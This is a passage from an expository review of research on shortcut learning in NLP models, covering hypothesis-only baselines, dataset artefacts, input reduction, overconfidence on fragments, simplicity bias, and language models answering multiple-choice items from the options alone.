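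A fairer test would count only the wrong answers. It would be a sign of overstability if a model gave the old answer much more often than the other wrong one, but if it gave both about equally often, the edited problem may have been too hard. Thatikonda and colleagues think difficulty is the better explanation for Qwen, which lost 22.7 points on FOLIO but seldom gave the old answer.

Even if a model clearly preferred the old answer, it might have remembered that answer from training or misread the edited sentence. Making the same edits to newly written problems, which no model could have memorized, would help to distinguish these explanations. All seven models were also small by the standards of 2026, so their retention rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. On Logical Deduction, the larger Gemma models returned to the old answer less often than the smallest one, but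 the rate did not fall steadily with size.

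## Why do models learn to rely on so few words?

A model may rely on a few words because a few words were usually enough to predict the answer in its training data. Training may also leave the model overconfident on fragments, which never appear among its training examples. It may also favor simple patterns over complicated ones that predict the answer equally well. These explanations are compatible, but some have stronger evidence than others.

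### Labels that half of each example gives away

One way to test the data is to train a partial-input model, which is given only one part of each example. An entailment label depends on both sentences, so a model that isn't given the premise should do little better than the majority-class rate, the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

On SNLI it did about twice as well. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It labeled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with a majority-class rate of 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9%, compared with 35.4%. In the same year, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses of ten datasets:

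| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Sentence pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (development set) | Crowdworkers | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| JOCI | Text-generating programs | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
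| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Rule-based edits of sentences | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Simplified photo captions | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On SPR, the network even beat the best published result for models that saw both sentences, which was 80.6%.

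The four datasets without any gain are also the four smallest. On each, the network gave every example the most common label, so it may have had too few examples to learn a pattern that exists. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and similar features predicted SICK's labels well. Testing a partial-input model can therefore prove that a dataset contains a giveaway, but not that it has none.

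The giveaways in SNLI and MNLI are dataset artefacts, patterns that predict the label but are not part of the task. Gururangan and colleagues looked for them with pointwise mutual information,

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) p(label))],

which is zero if a word is no more common with that label than elsewhere. "Outdoors" and "animal" were among the five words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI. Crowdworkers had apparently replaced specific words such as "dog" with general ones. To write a neutral hypothesis they often added a purpose or a cause, and to write a contradiction they used a negation, or had someone sleeping in a scene full of activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since their examples included "There are animals outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick". Length was informative too. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve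 tokens were neutral.

To reach 67%, the classifier had to combine many weak cues, because even the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI each appeared in at most 3.2% of them.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could still predict the label from the hypothesis alone when language models wrote the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on sentences from other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that these models share some patterns in their writing.

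#### Do models with the full input use these cues?

A cue can exist in a dataset without a full-input model depending on it. To test for this dependence, Gururangan and colleagues split the test examples into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. They then tested three leading networks that saw both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

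The gap is consistent with the networks relying on artefacts, but some of it probably has other causes. Examples with ambiguous wording or doubtful labels would be difficult for any model and more likely to end up in the hard group. The network also made considerable use of the premise, since it scored 72.7% on examples where the hypothesis misleads.

Testing a model on new data gives a more direct indication. Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, used input reduction to collect words that were enough for a prediction, then looked for those words in a different dataset. They counted a word as a shortcut if, on examples containing it, the model usually gave the same label but made more errors than on the dataset as a whole. In one test, they took a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and ran it on a second, deliberately harder entailment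 dataset. When the hypothesis contained "never", the model predicted contradiction 80.3% of the time, and its F1 score was 9.0 points below its overall score of 77.8.

Some of the shortcuts relied on words that are relevant to the label but don't determine it. A sentiment classifier trained on tweets labeled 97.5% of Amazon reviews containing "worst" as negative, but scored 25.4 points worse on these reviews than on all reviews. Haraguchi and colleagues think this is because neutral reviews often contain both praise and complaints, and the classifier relied on only one of them.

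#### Reading comprehension without the question

Reading comprehension has no fixed set of labels, so the natural baseline is guessing among the candidate answers. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained networks on examples with randomly assigned questions, or with passages of random text that included the candidate answers. The table shows results from one type of network for the first four datasets and from another for SQuAD.

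| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 10% |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% | 10% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | about 29% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | about 4% |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 | – |

(The guessing rates follow from the number of candidates, which is ten for the Children's Book Test and averages 3.5 for Who-did-What and 26 for CNN.)

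Each question in the first four datasets is a sentence with a word missing. The rest of the sentence often narrows down the missing word, so part of the question-only success is legitimate. Who-did-What asks for the names of real people, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the network memorized facts about some of them. CNN replaces all names with neutral markers, which may explain its much lower question-only score.

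They also found that a simpler network scored about the same on the names in the Children's Book Test when given only the last sentence of each passage (22.8%) as when given all twenty (22.6%). A better network reached 74.9%, so the simpler one may just have been unable to use the other nineteen sentences.

SQuAD is the exception, and Kaushik and Lipton call it unusually carefully designed because neither partial-input model came close to the full score. Yet input reduction had shortened SQuAD questions to an average of 2.27 words. A dataset can therefore require a model to use the question without requiring it to use most of the question's words.

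### When "how many" is enough

Type matching may explain how models learn to rely on so few words. Suppose a passage contains only one number and the question is "How many students attended the school in 1920?" The training loss for a question is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

1. At the start, the model might spread its probability evenly over 100 possible spans. Then p = 0.01 and the loss is 4.6.
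2. It learns that the answer to "how many" is a number. The passage has only one, so p rises toward 1 and the loss falls toward 0.
3. The words "students", "school" and "1920" cannot reduce the loss any further. Training on this question gives the model no reason to use them.

If a passage has two numbers, however, type matching alone leaves p at 0.5 and the loss at ln 2, or 0.69, and the model has to use other words to reduce it. But if only one passage in ten has two numbers, type matching leaves an average loss of just 0.07. Type matching has then achieved over 98% of the possible reduction, and learning what the rest of the question means would lower the average loss very little.

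A model trained this way would also be overstable. If someone changed "students" to "teachers", it would still give the only number in the passage.

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, tested how well networks could answer questions from such cues by giving them only the first few tokens of each question. One SQuAD question was about when hackers got into Sony Pictures' e-mail system. The passage had only one date, November 2014, and the network found it from the word "when" alone.

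On SQuAD as a whole, the F1 score was 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four tokens, 25.0 with two and 14.9 with one. With two tokens, the network gave at least a roughly correct answer (an F1 score of 0.5 or more) to 22.4% of questions in SQuAD, 29.7% in NewsQA, 20.0% in TriviaQA and 10.3% in NarrativeQA. The most extreme case was QAngaroo, where the score fell only from 49.3 to 47.5 when the network was given just the first token. QAngaroo's questions are database entries such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", so the first token names the type of fact.

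Type matching by itself therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of SQuAD. The first word of a question added almost nothing on average, since the score of 14.9 is practically the same as the 14.8 that Kaushik and Lipton got from a different network with no valid question. The test may miss some cases, because the first two tokens do not always reveal the type of answer. It may also count questions that the network solved for another reason, for example because one fact in the passage stood out.

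Another cue, word overlap with the question, could account for much of the difference. Sugawara and colleagues found that for 76.3% of SQuAD questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The network scored 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the others. A model could therefore use a distinctive word to find the right sentence and a question word to find the right type of phrase within it, so two or three words would often be enough. However, this would not explain why "did" was enough for the question about Tesla and Astor's money, because "did" identifies neither a sentence nor a type of answer.

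### Confidence that training never corrected

Feng and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to the training objective. Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model to maximize

Σ log f(y | x)

over complete training examples x with correct answers y. Each term is highest when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1. This pushes the model toward outputs with low entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. For three labels, entropy is zero if one label has all the probability and ln 3, about 1.10, if all three are equally likely.

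The training loss does not include fragments, so two models could have the same loss while one gives its top label a probability of 0.34 on the fragment "dancing" and the other gives it 0.98. The objective does not favor the first model, even though its uncertainty is more appropriate.

Earlier research had found a similar problem in image classifiers, which assigned confident labels to pure noise. Such inputs are called "rubbish examples", and Feng and colleagues argue that input reduction gradually turns a normal question into one. Training had never required the network to become less confident when the Broncos' name was removed from the question.

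#### Changing the objective

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on copies of their SQuAD network saved from every pass through the training data. The earlier copies gave similar results, so stopping sooner would not have helped. This counts against the explanation that a network becomes overconfident only late in training, when it can still reduce the loss by making its probabilities more extreme but no longer improves on new examples.

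They then changed the objective itself. They collected the reduced versions x̃ of the training examples and continued training the networks to maximize

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃)),

where H is the entropy and λ sets the weight of the second term. This rewards confidence on whole examples and uncertainty on fragments. Afterwards, input reduction stopped earlier. The average length of what remained rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, from 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and from 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. Accuracy on normal examples changed by less than one percentage point.

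The experiment shows that the objective can affect how short the fragments become, and that networks can learn to be less confident on them without losing accuracy. But it does not show that the original objective was the main reason for the short fragments, since directly penalizing a behavior can reduce it whatever its cause.

In a control experiment, Feng and colleagues repeated the training with randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths, and the fragments did not get longer. This further complicates the explanation, because random fragments should have helped if the networks had only lacked training in being uncertain on incomplete text. Apparently, the networks had to be trained on the particular fragments that made them overconfident.

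#### Better-calibrated models

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, tested the overconfidence account in another way. A well-calibrated model's confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Earlier research found that networks pretrained on large amounts of text, such as BERT, were better calibrated than older networks, even on unfamiliar kinds of text. If poor calibration caused the short fragments, these pretrained networks should need longer ones.

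Pretrained networks needed only slightly more words than an older one. On SQuAD, the shortened questions that preserved a model's answer averaged 2.04 words for the older network that Feng and colleagues had used, 2.32 for BERT and 2.65 for XLNet. BERT was more confident on the shortened question than on the full one in 85% of cases, partly because at each step the search removed the word whose absence left confidence highest.

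Longpre and colleagues also say that the newer networks' fragments were no easier for people to interpret, but their comparison contains an error. They list 31.7 as the percentage of exactly correct human answers for the older network, next to 32.0 for BERT and 26.0 for XLNet, but Feng and colleagues reported 31.7 as an F1 score. The F1 scores for BERT and XLNet were 41.6 and 37.6, so their fragments may have been slightly more informative. Longpre and colleagues' human readers also did better on full questions, which could explain part of the difference.

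The results are evidence against the idea that poor calibration in general produces short fragments. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that training never teaches a model to be uncertain about fragments, which applies equally to BERT and the older network. A model that is well calibrated on ordinary text from a new source won't necessarily have sensible confidence when its only input is the word "did".

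### A preference for simple features

The data and the objective do not determine which solution a model learns. If a single word and a complicated relation between two sentences both predict the label perfectly, a model could achieve the same low loss with either. Simplicity bias is the hypothesis that models tend to learn the simpler solution.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let the correct label y be +1 or −1, and let a classifier compute the score

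s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

The feature x₁ is a simple cue, such as a negation word, and always equals y in training. The feature x₂ represents the relation between the sentences. It is also always correct, but the network registers it only faintly at first, so x₂ = 0.2y. Both weights start at zero. With the logistic loss, each training step changes them in proportion to

(1 − p) for w₁ and 0.2(1 − p) for w₂,

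where p is the probability of the correct label. The weight w₂ therefore always remains a fifth of w₁. Its feature is also a fifth as large, so the relation contributes only 4% as much to the score as the cue does. As p approaches 1, both updates shrink toward zero, because there is little error left to correct, and the relation never catches up.

Suppose training stops when the confidence is 0.98. The classifier then behaves as follows:

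| Input | Probability of the label that the cue favors |
|---|---|
| Cue and relation agree | 0.980 |
| Cue alone | 0.977 |
| Cue and relation conflict | 0.973 |

The cue alone is a sufficient subset at a threshold of 0.95. The classifier is also overstable, since an edit that reverses the relation but keeps the cue has almost no effect. Yet the training data contained no reason to prefer the cue, and the classifier did learn something about the relation. This calculation does not account for the fact that real networks also learn their features during training, which can make a faint feature stronger.

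The experiments on text fit this account, but the training data could also explain their results. In the earlier SNLI tests, for example, networks that could use word order did much worse on examples where single words were misleading. But single words predicted most SNLI labels, so the networks could label most examples correctly without learning sentence structure. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a simple cue and a complicated one that are equally reliable in training but predict different labels in the test.

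Some of Kaushik and Lipton's results also count against a strong version of the hypothesis, that a model always learns to rely on only part of its input when doing so would improve its score. On one of the computer-generated bAbI tasks, a network given only the passage scored 60%, while one given both the passage and the question scored 39%. The second network could have matched the first by ignoring the question, but it did not learn to do so.

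### Do the fragments carry real signal?

If fragments contain patterns that hold throughout a dataset, a new model should be able to learn the task from fragments alone. In the image study described earlier, Carter and colleagues found that classifiers could do this when retrained on 5% of each photograph's pixels. One network reached 92.49% accuracy on reduced test images, compared with 92.52% for a network of the same design on full images. Four people averaged 19.2% when sorting reduced images into ten categories. On a larger dataset, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, while its full-image counterpart reached about 77%.

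If such a result is sound, the fragments do predict the label, so the original model's confidence in them is not simply a malfunction on strange inputs. The problem is not ordinary overfitting either, since that would lower test accuracy. More examples from the same source would contain the same patterns, and a test set from that source cannot reveal that a model depends on them. Only data from elsewhere can show whether the patterns hold more generally.

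However, the selection of pixels may itself have passed on information, because in both training and test images Carter and colleagues kept the pixels that best supported the label *predicted by the first classifier*. As an extreme example, a program might keep only the top-left pixel of every picture it labels a cat and the top-right pixel of every picture it labels a dog. A new classifier could then reproduce those labels from the positions of the pixels, even if their colors contained no information.

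Carter and colleagues point out that pixels selected with one type of network also worked for training another, in all six combinations they tried. This does not rule out that the pixels act as a code, because any network could learn to read one. Without retraining, the pixels transferred poorly. One network classified its own reduced images with 94.8% accuracy, but a separately trained network of the same design reached only 25.8% on them.

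The control with randomly chosen pixels avoids the problem, because a random choice cannot reveal the label. New networks trained on a random 5% of the pixels reached about 50% accuracy, five times the rate expected from guessing. Very sparse images therefore contain real signal, but it is uncertain how much more the selected pixels contain.

#### Programs and bug reports

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, did similar experiments with code search, code summaries and duplicate bug reports. In one example, the search request "Read a text file line by line" was reduced to the letters "red" and "lin", and the model still found the right code. They report that models trained on sufficient subsets performed almost as well as those trained on complete inputs. The question about how the pixels were selected also applies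 to these subsets.

Li and colleagues also masked 15%, 40% or 80% of the input without choosing particular words. At 80%, the accuracy of one system for detecting duplicate bug reports fell from 0.96 to 0.89, and the score of CodeBERT, a code search model, fell from 0.86 to 0.82 for Python. Li and colleagues describe the losses as within 10%, by which they mean 10 percentage points. The BLEU score of the weaker of two summary systems fell from 0.25 to 0.18, a relative loss of more than a quarter.

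It is also unclear whether the models received masked or complete requests when they were tested. According to the text, they found the right code from masked requests, but the tables list the masking rate as a property of pre-training. If Li and colleagues masked words only during pre-training, the models had complete inputs during the tests, and the results are weak evidence of how much of a request they needed. Li and colleagues conclude that the models learned "meaningless statistical signals", but they report no test of whether programmers could use the same fragments, and someone who saw "lin" might well guess "line".

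### Do other models accept the same fragments?

Testing a fragment on a second model without retraining avoids the problem of hidden labels, because the second model cannot learn a code. Longpre and colleagues did this for question answering. They measured the similarity between the fragments that two networks needed by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both fragments, with an adjustment for repeated words. For example, "who defeat" and "who Broncos defeat" share two of three distinct words, so their similarity is 67%.

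The fragments from two copies of the same network, trained from different random starting points, had an average similarity of 57.1%. Between different types of network, the average ranged from 26.0% to 32.1%, compared with about 13% for randomly shortened questions. The fragments are therefore not arbitrary, but they matched exactly across different types of network in at most 9.9% of cases.

Changing the training data had a comparable effect. When BERT models trained on three other datasets reduced SQuAD questions, their fragments were on average 39.4% similar to those of the model trained on SQuAD. If the fragments had come only from quirks of one dataset, they should have had little in common.

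The fragments also helped models trained on other datasets find the answer. Longpre and colleagues scored these models on full questions, on fragments, and on questions randomly shortened to the same length as the fragments. On average, the fragments closed 46.6% of the gap between the randomly shortened questions and the full ones. That is substantial, but too little to support the paper's statement that such models did "nearly as well" on fragments as on full inputs.

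Longpre and colleagues conclude that dataset bias does not explain the fragments, but their transfer results count only against causes specific to one dataset, not against causes that many datasets share. Although the datasets came from different sources, the answer in all of them was a stretch of text in a passage, so type matching and word overlap could work in each. The most common words in their SQuAD fragments included "what", "who", "how" and "when", as type matching would predict, but these words are also common in questions generally.

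Longpre and colleagues also trained BERT to be uncertain on fragments, using a simplified version of Feng and colleagues' method. Its average F1 score on datasets from other sources fell by 2.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.1. Some of the cues the model stopped using may therefore have been useful evidence, even if people could not recognize them.

### Interventions and correlations

The training objective has the most direct experimental support of the proposed causes. When Feng and colleagues changed the objective but kept the same networks and datasets, the fragments sufficient for a prediction became longer.

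Most of the evidence on dataset artefacts is correlational. Experiments with partial-input models prove that the cues exist, but the evidence that full-input models rely on them is that they make more errors where the cues mislead. An intervention would remove a cue from the training data and retrain the model. Gururangan and colleagues warn that this is difficult, because deleting every contradiction with the word "no" would turn "no" into a sign of the other two labels. In reading comprehension, the closest experiment is by Welbl and colleagues, who added altered, unanswerable questions to the training data. This made the replaced words affect the loss, and the model then overlooked fewer changes.

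Type matching has been only partly tested as an explanation. Sugawara and colleagues changed the questions given to a trained network, which shows what was enough for an answer but not why the network learned to rely on so little. A full test would add a second number to the training passages, retrain the network, and check whether "how many" was still enough. The results on simplicity bias in text are all correlational, because none of these experiments varied how simple a cue was while keeping its reliability the same.

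## Does confidence on a fragment show a fault in the model?

A model that answers with 91% confidence when given only the word "did" seems to be broken, but four objections weaken some, though not all, of the evidence for that conclusion. The model never learned how to handle such a text, and a search picked the fragment from among many others. The model may also have relied on different words when given the full text. Finally, a skilled reader can sometimes answer from a fragment too.

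### What should a model output for a fragment?

Most of the classifiers in the early experiments had no label for "cannot tell". An entailment network that receives the hypothesis "dancing" has to divide its probability among three labels. It could express doubt by giving each label equal probability, but nothing in its training rewarded this. Welbl and colleagues concede that it is unclear what behavior to expect from a model on unnatural text.

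There are at least two standards for the correct output on a fragment. Feng and colleagues held that a rubbish example belongs to no class, so the model should be as uncertain as possible. Another standard is that the model's probabilities should match the frequency of the labels. Suppose that 100 training examples would look the same if every word except "sleeping" were masked, and that 80 of them are contradictions. Giving "contradiction" a probability of 0.8 then minimizes the average training loss. By this standard, the model should be fairly confident rather than split its probability evenly. The two standards agree only if the fragment carries no information about the label.

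Confidence that matches the frequencies in a dataset can still be a fault when the model is used. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that based its decisions on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had put there because they already suspected cancer. Confidence on a picture of a ruler would match the frequencies in that dataset but would be useless for diagnosis.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why fragments are a problem even for someone who only wants to describe the model. Their example is a network that learns to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, one replaces it with a mask token and uses the network's output on that token in every calculation. The token never appeared in the training data, so the output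 depends largely on the network's random starting values and on settings its designers chose. The explanation therefore partly reflects those values and settings, although people expect it to reflect what the model learned from its data.

If removing a word changes a trained model's output, the removal caused the change. Hase and colleagues question what that change reveals, not whether the measurements are correct. Longpre and colleagues found that the fragments of two copies of one network partly overlap, which suggests that starting values strongly influence, but do not fully determine, which words suffice.

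How words are removed also matters. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI and on film reviews, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random, and compared the resulting accuracy. Using the mask token, or preventing the network from attending to the missing positions, reduced accuracy the least. Deleting the words, as Feng and colleagues did, reduced it by up to 4.7 points more on the film reviews with RoBERTa, and replacing their embeddings with zeros reduced it by up to 10.5 points more with BERT.

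Hase and colleagues treat the loss of accuracy as a sign of how strange the input was to the network. This is doubtful for one of their methods, which averages the predictions over plausible replacement words from a language model. Its texts should look the most natural, yet it regularly did more than 10 points worse than the best method. The replacement words can change the meaning of a sentence, which would lower accuracy without making the input strange.

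### Training on masked text

If fragments cause trouble because they are unfamiliar to the model, the model can be trained on them. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every example to the training data, keeping the original label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. On randomly masked texts it rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the methods of removing words almost disappeared.

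This training also gives fragments a correct output, which is the frequency of the labels. Hase and colleagues then searched each text for the fragments that made the network most confident in its original prediction. The table shows the average change in confidence, in percentage points, from the full text to the best fragments found, across the same four lengths.

| Dataset | Normal training | Training with masked texts |
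|---|---|---|
| SNLI | +1.7 | −14.2 |
| BoolQ | +1.2 | +3.5 |
| FEVER | +2.0 | +3.7 |
| MultiRC | +10.2 | +9.8 |
| Evidence Inference | +20.8 | +20.3 |

On SNLI the objection holds up well. With normal training, the network was slightly more confident on the best fragments than on the full sentences, and with masked training it was clearly less confident. Much of the original confidence therefore arose because the network had not been trained on fragments.

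On the other four datasets, masked training made little difference and the best fragments still raised confidence, so unfamiliar input cannot be the main reason there. The networks were not necessarily at fault, though. Each of these datasets pairs a question or claim with a document, and the search never removed words from the question. A tenth of a long document can contain all the evidence needed to answer the question, and leaving out the rest also removes any evidence against that answer.

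Masked training does not fully remove the objection either. The networks were trained on random fragments, but the search selected exceptional ones, which may still be unlike almost everything in the training data.

### The best of many fragments

A search that tries many fragments will find some that preserve the prediction by chance. Imagine a network that labels one-word hypotheses at random, choosing each of the three entailment labels equally often. If a hypothesis has seven words, the chance that at least one of them receives the original label is

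1 − (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.94.

A search over single words would succeed for 94% of such hypotheses, even though the network's labels for single words are meaningless. So Feng and colleagues' average of 1.50 words for reduced SNLI hypotheses is unremarkable on its own.

Chance is a weaker explanation for SQuAD, where the network had to mark exactly the same span. A ten-word question has 55 fragments of one or two words. If a network chose at random among 100 spans each time, at least one fragment would preserve the answer for 1 − 0.99⁵⁵, or about 42%, of questions. The rate would be lower for Feng and colleagues' search, which tried only some of the fragments. Chance could explain more of the results if the network favored one span in a paragraph regardless of the question, which a blank question would reveal.

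The obvious control is to run the model on random fragments of the same length. Feng and colleagues used random fragments when they asked people which of two fragments they preferred and when they tested their new training objective, but they did not report how often the original networks kept their predictions on random fragments, or with what confidence. Their results therefore show that very short fragments with this property usually exist, but not that a typical short fragment has it.

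Carter and colleagues ran this control on photographs, with networks trained on complete images:

| Network | Full image | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks were on average slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full images, but they did no better on random pixels than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time with ten categories. The networks therefore need a particular 5% of an image, not just any 5%, and finding it takes a long search.

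Sufficient fragments of text seem easier to find. One of the search methods that Hase and colleagues tested drew random fragments and kept the best, limited to about 1,000 runs of the model. On SNLI, with normal training, confidence was 1.5 points higher on the fragments it kept than on the full text, almost the same gain as with the best dedicated search. Fragments chosen with LIME, which ranks the words once, lowered confidence by 20 points. So a sophisticated search isn't needed, but these fragments were still the best of many draws, and the average draw may have done far worse.

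If a model's 0.9 confidence on a fragment is unjustified, it remains unjustified even if the fragment is rare and took a long search to find. Selecting fragments for high confidence does weaken claims about how much text a model typically needs and which words it relies on.

### Sufficient words that the model did not use

Even a fragment that passes the random control may not have contributed to the original prediction. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020) show this in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* with a model made of explicit rules, so its workings are known. The model rates the taste of a beer. It assigns every opinion word to the nearest aspect word, such as "taste" or "smell", and counts "amazing" as 1 point. It treats masked words as neutral but keeps their positions.

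The review is "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The first "amazing" is next to "Tastes" and earns the taste 1 point. The second is nearest to "smell", so the model ignores it when it rates the taste. (Camburu and colleagues print a score of 0.6 for this review, but their rules give 1.)

If we mask every word except "Tastes" and the second "amazing", "Tastes" becomes the aspect word nearest to "amazing", and the taste again scores 1. The two words are a minimal sufficient subset, but the model used the second "amazing" only because the masking had removed "smell".

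Shapley values, another way of assigning importance, do better here. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added. Only four words matter in this review, and they can be added in 24 orders. The second "amazing" changes the score in only two of these, where "Tastes" is added first and the second "amazing" is added next. Its value is 2/24, or 0.08, compared with 0.42 for the first "amazing".

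But Shapley values can also mislead. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", a model that rates only the smell bases its score on "peculiar". The Shapley calculation gives "Tastes" twice the importance of "peculiar", because the model applies "horrible" to the smell whenever "Tastes" is missing. In this case, the sufficient subset, "peculiar smell", describes the model correctly.

#### Premises that a model could have ignored

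A trained network can also use more of the text than would be enough for its prediction. Hypothesis-only models show that the hypothesis is often enough to predict an SNLI label, but those are separate models trained without premises. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a network given the premise uses it. Their RoBERTa model trained on hypotheses alone reached 70% accuracy, and the one trained on full pairs reached 91%.

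They then chose 300 SNLI examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." The original premise contradicted it, because she was walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, an ox carried her through the Sahara. Since the hypothesis stayed the same, a model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old label.

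| Original label | New label | Full-input model correct |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |

Accuracy averaged 73%, and it was about the same on 300 examples from a related task. The network had usually learned to use the premise, even where it could have done without it. Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but in the last row, where the hypothesis had originally been neutral and the new premise entailed it, the network was wrong more often than not. It also stayed highly confident in the old label on a small group of examples in the related task.

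Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test for ten datasets. They point out that running a full-input model on half of an example cannot separate inattention from odd behavior on unfamiliar input. Their test instead keeps both halves:

1. Take an example for which the model predicts some relation, such as entailment or contradiction.
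2. Replace one half with the same half of a random other example, so that the premise might become "The dog barked."
3. Count how often the prediction changes. The two halves are now almost certainly unrelated, so it should.

A manual check of 50 examples per dataset confirmed that the prediction should have changed in 92% to 100% of cases. Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on one half of the input depended mainly on the dataset, and that models did not always rely on a cue that was present in the data. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, became more accurate but less attentive when its prompt contained more worked examples.

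The test is easy to pass because a random premise shares almost nothing with the hypothesis. A network could pass by detecting that the topics differ and still fail to detect a single changed name.

### Multiple-choice answers without the question

A model might also succeed on part of the input through skill. A student who sees only the four options of an exam question can often rule some out, or work out what the question must have been. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, investigated whether language models do this. They gave twelve models, released in 2024 and 2025, only the answer options for 1,000 items each from ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects).

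All twelve models did well above the 25% or so that guessing would give, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the others, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Model | ARC, direct answer | ARC, with reasoning | MMLU, direct answer | MMLU, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
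| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

Reasoning improved these scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and collection, compared with at least 25 when the models also had the question. Having GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly.

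The prompt told the models to use "any strategy necessary", so guessing did not mean they had failed to notice that the question was missing. Balepur and colleagues also added "I don't know" as an option for these six models on ARC and MMLU. They report that accuracy consistently fell, but it rose in 7 of the 24 comparisons and never fell by more than five points.

To find out how the models chose, Balepur and colleagues read 180 reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3. They identified five strategies: recalling facts about an option, eliminating false options, noticing patterns among the options, guessing the missing question, and using shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number. Shallow cues appeared in some traces, but the other strategies, which draw on knowledge that the exam is meant to test, were more common.

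On ARC, traces with a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in a correct answer as traces without one. When a model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where it then answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly. The figures for MMLU were 77% and 13%.

This is decent evidence that some of the success came from reconstructing the question. However, merely trying to guess the question did not predict success in either collection, so the strategy worked only when the guess was good. The models might also have remembered the questions from training, since both collections are public. No guess matched a question word for word, but Balepur and colleagues say they cannot rule out this kind of leakage.

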